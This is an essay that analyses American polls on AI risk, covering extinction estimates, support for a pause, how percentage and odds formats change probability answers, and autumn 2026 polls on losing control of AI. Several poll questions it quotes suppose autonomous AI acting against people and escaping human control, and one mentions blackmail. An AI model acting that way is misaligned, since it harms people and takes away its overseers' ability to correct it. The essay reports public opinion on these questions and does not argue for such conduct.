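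In the 2024 and 2025 surveys, people also rated their agreement with several views of AI on a scale from −3 to +3. In 2025, the average was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses a significant danger and −0.3 for one in favour of speeding up its development. In 2024, people who agreed with the statement about danger also tended to agree that ethical problems such as biased algorithms should take priority over more speculative harms (a correlation of 0.49), even though the second statement plays down the first. They were less likely to support faster development (−0.34). A general wariness of AI fits both results better than acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, which could explain the first correlation but should have made the second positive.

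### The most likely cause of extinction

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%. Six percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, perhaps because far more Democrats chose climate change.

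The 4% is consistent with the 22% who thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, because a person can think AI quite likely to end humanity and nuclear war even more likely. At least 18% of adults (22 − 4) must have thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely and still chosen another cause. Since respondents chose only one cause, AI would have received 0% if everyone had considered it the second most likely.

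### Support for a pause and for the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause on some AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked three versions of the question and found support between 57% and 61%. Rethink Priorities attributed the open letter to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and the case against it to other technology leaders instead of unnamed critics. It also offered a neutral answer, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen a side.

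The neutral answer doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 67% of people who took a side supported the pause (51 / 76), compared with 75% for YouGov's balanced version (60 / 80). The less impressive description of the letter's supporters may have lowered support, although the two surveys also had different samples.

Support for a pause was higher among people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. But it didn't depend only on believing in very powerful AI, since women were more supportive than men even though they were more sceptical that AI would become more intelligent than people.

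In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifty-nine percent agreed and 26% disagreed. YouGov found 55% agreement that month, and the AI Policy Institute found 70% for the same sentence in July.

People can disagree with the statement without dismissing the danger. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, only 23% of those who disagreed said that AI would not cause extinction. A more common reason was that other problems were more important.

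### What people think others believe

Some respondents may hide their real views for fear of sounding unhinged if they expect AI to kill everyone, or naive if they doubt it. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of the population believed that extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. People who won't admit to an embarrassing belief may still be willing to say how common they think it is.

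Most respondents (64%) guessed that the share was between 0% and 20%. From the ranges respondents chose, Elsey and Moss estimated an average guess of 18% and a median of 13%. Both are higher than the 9% who expressed the belief themselves, possibly because some people who held it did not say so.

The evidence for this is weak, as Elsey and Moss acknowledged. People may overestimate how many others share the belief, and few have practice guessing such numbers. If the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high, so careless guesses raise the average. The median, which is less sensitive to extreme guesses, was only 4 points above 9%.

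In a 2024 British survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to name three likely causes of extinction in their own words, and 9% mentioned AI, compared with about 17% when YouGov provided a list. Without a list, some people may have worried that AI would sound silly, and others may just not have thought of it.

### Describing AI as computers that think for themselves

Rethink Priorities' results differed most from those of an earlier poll on whether AI would do more good or harm. Monmouth University (2023) interviewed a probability sample of 805 adults by telephone in late January.

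| | Monmouth University, January 2023 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
| Equal amounts | 46% | 19% |
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |

Monmouth's interviewers had defined AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". They then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able" to develop such computers, as if AI did not exist yet. Elsey and Moss suggested that the description might make people imagine hostile or frightening machines. Someone picturing a robot with a will of its own could well answer differently from someone thinking of ChatGPT.

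The answer options also differed. Monmouth offered only the three answers in the table, so people who expected slightly more good than harm may have chosen "about equal". Rethink Priorities offered several degrees of good and harm. Comparing Gallup's results with Quinnipiac's suggests that the answer options make a large difference. Gallup asks about the effect AI has, not about machines that scientists might one day develop, but offers the same three answers as Monmouth. The share who saw more good than harm was about 10% in 2023, 13% in 2024, about 12% in 2025 and about 9% in 2026. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about people's day-to-day lives in March 2026 without offering a middle answer, 34% expected more good than harm.

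The finer answer options can't explain why the share expecting more harm than good was 10 points lower in Rethink Priorities' survey than in Monmouth's poll. They let people move out of the middle in either direction, which should have raised that share or left it unchanged. Monmouth's definition may not explain the gap either, because Gallup also found 40% seeing more harm than good in 2023.

The sample is a more likely explanation. Monmouth and Gallup use probability samples, while people who join Prolific may think better of AI than other Americans of the same age, education and party. If so, Rethink Priorities' figures for worry and extinction may also be too low. Elsey and Moss found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI. But their respondents were also more supportive of regulation, with 70% in favour of a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves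 drugs, compared with 55% in Monmouth's poll. Opinion may have shifted in the eleven weeks between the surveys, when the open letter came out.

Monmouth also asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Twenty-five percent were very worried, 30% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 16% not at all worried. The question was about a possible threat, had no deadline and followed the definition about computers that think for themselves, all of which might have raised the share who said they were worried.

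Yet the 55% who were worried in Monmouth's poll is not far from the 46% who were concerned in YouGov's first poll, in April. In the YouGov poll, 13% were not sure, while Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and almost nobody did. Among people who gave an opinion, 56% were worried in Monmouth's poll and 53% were concerned in YouGov's. Monmouth's description of AI therefore had little effect on this question, unless another difference between the polls offset its effect.

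Monmouth had asked the same question in April 2015 and found 44% worried. The 11-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 8 points. That figure is based on the published 2023 margin of 5.7 points and assumes that weighting reduced precision as much in 2015. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good stayed almost the same (42% and 41%), as did the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy (72% and 73%). Worry about extinction therefore grew without a general turn against AI, whereas the rise that YouGov found in 2025 came with one. People who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage is not an obvious explanation.

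In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. YouGov found the opposite in April, and older people in Rethink Priorities' survey were also less likely to see any chance of extinction. Monmouth's 15-point gap is barely larger than chance would usually produce, but it is a reason not to conclude from opt-in polls alone that young Americans were the most afraid of extinction in 2023.

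## Asking for a probability in percentages or in odds

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of answers such as "somewhat likely", but the number people give can depend heavily on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of the public about human extinction in two formats. When the question asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

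### The institute's two public surveys

The surveys accompanied a tournament on existential risk that ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

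For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities also used. According to Williams, they came "largely from the UK and US", so their answers can't be treated as American opinion. The answers are still good evidence of how much a question's format can matter, since there is no obvious reason why Americans would be unaffected by it.

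| Median estimate for 2100 | Public, percentage | Public, "1 in X" | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The public's percentages fell between those of the two specialist groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says he first wondered whether the team had learned anything from asking the specialists.

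The institute then went back to the same people with about ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their new median for extinction from any cause was lower by a factor of:

15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

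For extinction by AI, the factor was 600,000 (30,000,000 / 50). With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. The two figures would lead a government to very different conclusions about how much to spend on prevention.

The institute also asked the public in which year humanity would go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If the risk is the same every year and 2500 is the date by which extinction becomes as likely as not, the chance of extinction by 2100 is:

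1 − 0.5^(78/478) = 0.11, or 11%

On the same assumption, if the chance of extinction by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving for about 800 million years. The year respondents gave fits the percentage far better than the odds. But they may not have thought carefully about the year either. A reader of Williams's post suspected that people had pictured one or two ways for humanity to end and written down a date for them. The median respondent also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, although about 62 billion would be born by 2500 at the current rate of 130 million a year.

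### Why the median and the mean can be far apart

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people put the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million and the other 100 put it at 20%. The median is 1 in 30 million, but the mean is:

0.9 × (1 / 30,000,000) + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

The mean depends almost entirely on the 100 highest answers, but the median wouldn't change if all 100 were 90%. This happens whenever answers cover many orders of magnitude and most are near zero. For example, on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%.

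Averaging odds is even riskier. If one person answers 1 in 2 and another 1 in 1,000,000, their mean probability is about 25%, but averaging the 2 and the 1,000,000 gives odds of about 1 in 500,000. The median largely avoids this problem, because converting odds to percentages doesn't change the order of the answers.

But the median can also change sharply when a few people change their answers. Suppose 520 people say 2% and 480 say 1 in 30 million. The median is 2%. If 50 people move from the first group to the second, the median drops to 1 in 30 million, although 95% of the sample has not changed its answer. The institute's result therefore doesn't mean that a typical respondent cut their estimate by a factor of 750,000. Some may have cut it by more and others not at all.

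Answers also varied widely in an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities. The most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. That median is more than seven times the 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so two surveys can produce very different estimates even when both report percentages.

### The unit and the examples changed together

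The second survey both replaced percentages with odds and added the examples, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the estimates. Being asked twice may also have had an effect, because people who have just given a number and are then shown a list of rare events may conclude that the researchers found their first answer too high. A control group that answered the percentage question twice would have shown how much of the drop came from being asked again.

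Some respondents may also have misunderstood the odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made this error might have written a large X to express a large risk.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed two main explanations. One was that the format suggests what sort of event the question is about. People mostly see odds used for tiny chances, as in a lottery, and percentages for chances between about 5% and 95%, as in an election forecast. The reader who suggested this also thought that 0.1% feels low but 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other.

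This can't be the whole explanation, because people did give tiny percentages when asked about a near date. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

The other explanation was anchoring, the pull that numbers shown in a question exert on the number a person gives. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents has several very small numbers in mind and may start from one of them. A reader who favoured this explanation offered a small bet on it, and proposed testing it by showing the same rare events as percentages, and common events as odds. Adding a group for common events as percentages gives a complete experiment:

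| | Rare events as examples | Common events as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Death by lightning, 0.0003% | Rolling a five, 17% |
| Odds | Death by lightning, 1 in 300,000 | Rolling a five, 1 in 6 |

The institute would randomly assign new respondents to the four groups. If only the unit matters, both groups that answer in odds will give low estimates. If only the examples matter, the low estimates will come from both groups that see rare events. If both matter, the lowest estimates should come from the group that sees rare events and answers in odds.

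This would not take a large sample. Because the answers are so spread out, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, on which one unit is a factor of ten. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 units, which is a very wide spread. With 912 people, 456 would answer in each unit, and the margin of error for the difference between them would be:

1.96 × 3 × √(2 / 456) = 0.39

That is a factor of about 2.5, tiny compared with the factor of 750,000 the researchers would be trying to explain. Zero has no logarithm, so they would have to replace answers of zero with a very small number and check that the number they chose didn't affect the result.

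### Later work on small probabilities

The institute has since tested the effect of the examples listed with the question, but not the effect of asking for odds instead of percentages. When it repeated the odds question without the lowest probabilities on the list, several people chose the lowest one left, so their answers depended on the examples they were shown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

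Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Anchoring alone doesn't explain the change, because her new guess was well above the lightning figure. But Rodriguez knew enough about allergies and lightning to help her compare the two risks, and there is no past death rate to consult for extinction by AI.

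Researchers can find out which formats work best by asking questions with known answers. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about small probabilities, though Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. A format that works for questions about lightning might still fail for questions about extinction, so Karger proposed approaching the harder question in steps, for instance by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now.

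A reader of the institute's research plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggested asking people first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. People wouldn't need to know the odds of being struck by lightning to answer. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction by any biological cause and 0.8% for extinction by natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either number.

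The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask the public for probabilities. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, including one directly caused by AI.

### Menus of probabilities

A pollster can also have people choose a probability from a list. This rules out unreadable answers, but the numbers on the list can act as anchors. For example, a menu might have 33 options, starting at 0.0001%, then rising in steps of five points from 10% to 95% and ending at 100%. Fourteen of the options are below 10%, and only two are above 90%. Respondents may reasonably assume that the pollster put the most options where most people's answers fall, and that 1% or 3% is therefore a normal answer while 95% is eccentric. The low options also come first, which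 probably draws a few more people to them.

A careless respondent who clicks at random on this menu has a 42% chance (14 / 33) of choosing a probability below 10%, and the middle option is 20%. On a menu that runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the chance is 9% (1 / 11) and the middle option is 50%. Random clicking would therefore look like moderate optimism in the first poll and deep uncertainty in the second.

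An evenly spaced menu also influences answers. If its lowest options are 0% and 10%, someone who believes the chance is 1% has to choose either zero or ten times their estimate.

Removing the options doesn't necessarily help. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in oesophageal cancer marked several probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so few labels to guide them, and they seemed to space their marks for tidiness. Since even specialists had this difficulty with a disease they treat, members of the public would probably look for clues when marking the probability of human extinction on such a line.

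### Ranking risks without putting a number on them

Karger said a pessimistic reading of these results is that researchers should "throw out all these numbers" because nobody is good at forecasting rare events. An estimate that can change by a factor of 750,000 is hard to call a belief. Experts have similar trouble. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116. A staff member at the institute thought experts would be less sensitive than the public to the choice between percentages and odds, because most had already formed a view. The institute had not tested this when Karger gave the interview in September 2024.

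People may be able to rank risks even if they can't put a number on them, and the institute's medians offer some support for this. The median for extinction by AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause in the percentage survey (2 / 5) and 50% in the odds survey (15 / 30), even though both medians were far lower in the odds survey. But these two risks are easy to rank, because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The percentage survey did badly on a harder comparison, between AI and nuclear war. The median was 2% for both, although far more people in YouGov's April 2023 poll called extinction by nuclear war likely than called extinction by AI likely. Many respondents probably chose a small round number for both.

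Whether extinction by AI ranks above or below everyday dangers also depends on the format. The 2% chance given in percentages is 6,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, while the 1 in 30 million given in odds is a hundredth of it. Respondents who saw lightning on the list could make that comparison directly, which is a reason to trust their odds more than their percentages. But someone who picks the lowest number on a list may only mean that extinction is less likely than everything else on it, in which case their answer is an upper limit on their estimate.

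A percentage can give a misleading impression of how worried someone is, even when that person is well informed. Karger recalled a podcast in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan called herself an optimist and said it was maybe 15%, about 40 times the superforecasters' median. A pollster who recorded only that number would rank her with the most worried people in the tournament, although her description of herself would suggest she was among the least worried.

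The sceptics are therefore right that a median of 2% or 15% depends too much on the format to be used in a cost-benefit calculation or to support a headline about how great Americans think the risk is. Comparisons between groups or years are safer if the format stays the same, although a group that is more easily swayed by examples could still appear less worried than it is.

A pollster could also avoid asking for numbers. Each respondent would see one event, chosen at random from a set ranging in likelihood from a coin toss to a lottery win, and say whether extinction by AI this century is more or less likely. If respondents shown death by lightning split evenly, the median estimate would be about 1 in 300,000.

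## Polls on losing control of AI in autumn 2026

Three American polls published in September and October 2026 covered the danger that AI might act against people on its own. CBS News asked whether people worry about this, Quinnipiac University asked whether it concerns them more than human misuse of AI, and AP-NORC asked how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control. None of these questions measures how likely Americans think a loss of control is.

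CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out first, on 18 September, days after the warnings from AI insiders and the Politico poll. CBS polls with YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel. Their May survey had a sample of 2,064 adults, weighted by gender, age, race and education (CBS News, 2026).

The Quinnipiac University Poll released its results on 30 September. It draws a probability sample by calling random landline and mobile numbers. Its previous AI poll, in March, reached 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points after allowing for weighting. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 members of its probability panel online or by telephone between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

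### Concern about human survival

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Like other statements about what AI "could" do, this is a weak claim, and "potentially" weakens it further. When YouGov asked the same month about AI actually causing the end of the human race, a smaller share were concerned, even among liberals (61%).

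Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. Respondents could answer "very concerned" whether they imagined a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus or an AI that nobody can switch off. The 73% may therefore include people who worry about misuse but not about losing control.

Six months earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll had asked how concerned people were about AI in general. Then, too, 38% were very concerned, and 42% were somewhat concerned. It is odd that a question about a threat to human survival drew as many "very concerned" answers as one about AI in general. The September warnings may have turned vague unease into fear for human survival. But some people who dislike AI may also say they are "very concerned" about whatever harm the interviewer mentions, as YouGov's 2025 surveys suggested.

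### Misuse against autonomous AI

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, 33% chose autonomous AI agents, 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web or sending emails, and "autonomous" suggests that nobody is directing it.

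A forced choice like this shows which danger worries each person more, but not how much either one worries them. The two imaginary populations in the table would give the same answers to Quinnipiac's question. In population A, 90% of people worry about both dangers, and most of them worry slightly more about misuse. In population B, nobody worries about both.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
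| Worried about misuse | 90% | 60% |
| Worried about autonomous AI | 90% | 30% |
| Chooses misuse when forced | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses autonomous AI when forced | 30% | 30% |

The CBS News poll helps distinguish these cases because respondents could worry about both dangers. It found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using them to do harm. Since a majority holds each worry, some people must hold both. The American public therefore looks more like population A than population B, and it would be wrong to read Quinnipiac's 33% as the share of Americans who worry about autonomous AI.

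The 19-point gap shows that many more people put misuse first, but each of them may be only slightly more worried about it. The poll therefore doesn't establish that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, as Brian O'Neill, the computer scientist who commented on the poll for Quinnipiac, said.

The forced choice may also draw answers from people who aren't especially worried about either danger. A quarter of the sample was not concerned about a threat to human survival, yet 85% picked one of the two dangers, so at least 10% of the sample (25 + 85 − 100) did both. Those answers are compatible, since AI can harm humanity without threatening its survival.

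Others may have found the choice too hard. Only about 2% gave no answer to the question about human survival, compared with 12% for this one. Some of the extra 10% were probably equally concerned about both, an answer that Quinnipiac did not report as an option.

Chance can't explain why misuse came first. Because both shares come from the same question, and one rises when the other falls, the margin of error for the gap is larger than for either share. With a sample no larger than in March, the simple margin is:

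1.96 × √((0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²) / 1,397) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

Weighting would widen that to about 6 points, still far below the 19-point gap. The order of the answers is unlikely to account for the gap either. In Mercer's online experiment, moving an answer to the front raised its share by 7 points on average. Even if Quinnipiac's order gave misuse 7 points, all taken from the other danger, misuse would still lead by 45% to 40% with the order reversed.

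One reason for the lead may be that people distrust those who control AI, which gives them good reason to fear an AI that does exactly what its owners want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said not so much, and 3% said a lot. Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

Misuse is also easier to believe in because it doesn't require AI to have its own goals or be smarter than people. Anyone who has received a scam message written by a chatbot has seen a small example. Respondents may have counted such everyday harms as "harm to humanity", though the phrase suggests something larger.

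Some cases fit both of Quinnipiac's answers. If a criminal uses an AI agent to steal money and the agent chooses its own victims, both a person and an autonomous agent have done harm. Demand Progress's September 2025 question mixed the two dangers by giving both weapons development and blackmail as examples, so people who said yes could have had either in mind. Quinnipiac's choice is more informative, but it would be better still if people first rated each danger separately. A pollster could then see how many people who put misuse first were nearly as worried about autonomous AI.

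### What it means to call human control important

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This kind of question measures what people value, and people can value a safeguard without expecting to need it. For example, most people would say it is extremely important for an airliner to have working brakes, even if they aren't worried about flying.

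How much a safeguard matters also depends on what would happen without it. Someone who sees a 1% chance of losing control, with a million deaths if it happens, expects 10,000 deaths on average. So does someone who sees a 50% chance and 20,000 deaths. Both could answer "extremely important" despite disagreeing about how likely loss of control is. Someone else might give the same answer without weighing the risk, because they believe people should be in charge of machines.

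Quinnipiac's March poll suggests this last view is common. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent still wanted both an AI and a human to read them, and 14% wanted only a human, so at least 95% wanted a person involved. In the same poll, 80% were unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. People who gave these answers would probably also tell AP-NORC that human control is important, though neither question was about AI escaping control.

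AP-NORC let people rate each government priority separately, so they could rate several as highly important. About as many gave high importance to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control, and most also gave high importance to the economy and the environment. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that made registered voters choose between two priorities. Eight in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The share who put competition first was less than half the share who called it highly important in AP-NORC's poll. The samples and dates differ, but one would expect such a gap when many people value both goals and only one poll makes them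 choose.

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, for their article on the AP-NORC poll. His main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he didn't know where the technology would end up. Someone with these views could call human control of AI extremely important and still rank it below jobs.

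High totals also leave little room for groups to differ. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call human control highly important, but they disagreed on whether AI is developing too fast. If nearly everyone in both parties can accept a goal as it is worded, their agreement is weak evidence of which policies they would support. Quinnipiac had a similar result when it asked about "guardrails" for AI systems, which 74% called very important and 17% somewhat important. The word covers anything from warning labels to a ban. The total was lower when Quinnipiac asked about candidates for office, with 71% preferring those who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

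### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Quinnipiac asked people which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two statements or gave no opinion. CBS described its own results similarly, in a headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". It also found optimism about scientific advances from AI, which would give people a reason not to want development stopped.

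The share of people who choose to stop AI development depends heavily on the other answers offered, so these results may not mean that stopping is unpopular. Suppose each person has a preferred speed for AI development, from 0 for a complete stop to 100 for today's pace, and picks the nearest answer. If the only answers are stopping and continuing at today's pace, everyone below 50 chooses to stop. If the pollster adds "slow down" at 50, only people below 25 still choose to stop. Those between 25 and 50 now count as supporters of a slowdown, even though their views have not changed.

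If Quinnipiac's poll had not offered the option to slow down, support for stopping could have been anywhere from 30% to 77%. It would have stayed at 30% if none of the 47% who chose slowing down had chosen stopping instead, and reached 77% if all of them had.

The Politico poll earlier that month offered no middle option, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac's results would match this if about 38% of the people who chose to slow down (18 of the 47 percentage points) preferred a stop to carrying on. The comparison is inexact because Politico's question gave a different reason for pausing, that AI is already "good enough", and about a fifth of its sample chose neither side.

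Support for a halt is higher still when people can also support the alternatives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third of the sample must have supported both, although development can't continue slowly during a pause. Presumably they wanted a stricter policy than the current one and would have accepted either. In Quinnipiac's poll, they would have had to choose one.

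The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports the highest figure, with 82% of likely voters agreeing that companies should have to prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it. The question used an agree/disagree format, so people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may have raised the figure. It also concerned a kind of AI that many respondents may think is far away or impossible, and a ban on building it would affect them little today.

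| Poll | Choice offered | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree with no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for a pause until safety is proven, alongside support for slow development | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down or two other statements | 30% |

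The questions also differ in other ways, so the middle option can't account for the whole 52-point range. A split-sample experiment could isolate its effect. If Quinnipiac offered "slow down" to only half of 1,400 respondents, the margin of error for the difference in support for stopping between the two halves would be about 6 points after weighting. An effect as large as the 18-point gap between Quinnipiac's result and Politico's would be easy to detect.

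Which format is better depends on the policies under consideration. The middle option lets people with moderate views answer accurately, but it also attracts people without a firm view, who may see slowing down as a safe compromise. It is also vague, because a slowdown could mean delaying a product by a month or cutting computing power in half. If Congress had to choose between a moratorium and doing nothing, a two-way question would be a better guide to public support than the 30%. If it could also pass a law that slowed development, Quinnipiac's question would be more useful. In the simple model, slowing down would beat stopping by as much as 70 to 30 and a faster pace by at least 77 to 23.

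AP-NORC asked about the current speed of AI development, not what anyone should do about it, and 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The 64% includes both people who want a complete halt and people who would be satisfied with a slightly slower pace. Even so, it is 13 points below the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop or slow down. If Quinnipiac asked about pace after its questions on human survival and guardrails, as the order of its press release suggests, the earlier questions may have made people more cautious. Quinnipiac's statement about stopping also mentioned safety, while AP-NORC's answers gave no reason for preferring any speed.

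Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the pace of AI was "too fast". This 22-point gap is about three times the margin of error for groups of around 700 people each. People under 30 were also more likely to say so than people aged 60 and over. Judging AI's speed is different from judging its danger. Kelly Opp, a Republican from New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that its speed "doesn't really bother me".

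People who accept a slowdown don't necessarily want one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 77% chose to stop or slow down. At least 9% of the sample therefore supported the standards without choosing to stop or slow down.

### Whether the autumn results were new

Large majorities already supported human control of AI before the September warnings. In an AI Policy Institute poll on 10 and 11 June 2026, 84% of likely voters agreed that Congress should ensure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for the off switch ranged from 83% among Republicans to 88% among Democrats. The poll surveyed 1,007 people online, had a margin of error of 4.2 points, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks (AI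 Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its question about Congress presupposes that there is a risk to address. But AP-NORC, which doesn't campaign on AI, found about the same level of support when it asked a different question of a probability sample. Both results are consistent with the public's long-held view that people should be in charge of AI, and neither is evidence that the warnings changed that view.

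The expectation of losing control also predated the autumn polls. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 63% said AI was at least somewhat likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, though only 25% said this was very likely. That poll is still a better measure of what people expect than any of the three autumn polls, even if a tendency to call every prediction likely inflated its results.

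Autonomous AI also came second in an earlier poll that made voters choose between two worries. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. As with Quinnipiac's 33%, this doesn't mean few of them worried about control.

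The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast had hardly changed since the winter. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view, one point below AP-NORC's figure seven months later. A YouGov poll for The Economist that spring found 71%, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

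The other answers did differ between the two probability samples.

| | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

Only Pew reported a "not sure" answer. If AP-NORC's respondents had no such option, the table suggests that many undecided people chose "about right". Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in Pew's survey (63 / 84) and 65% in AP-NORC's (64 / 99). Opinion may have been steady, or it may have softened slightly while the missing option hid the change. The surveys show no sign of a jump in the "too fast" share after the September warnings.

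Quinnipiac's March question about pace can't settle this, because Quinnipiac asked how the pace compared with people's expectations. Fifty-one percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 38% said about as fast. An enthusiast delighted by the speed could answer "faster", and a critic who always expected companies to be reckless could answer "about as fast".

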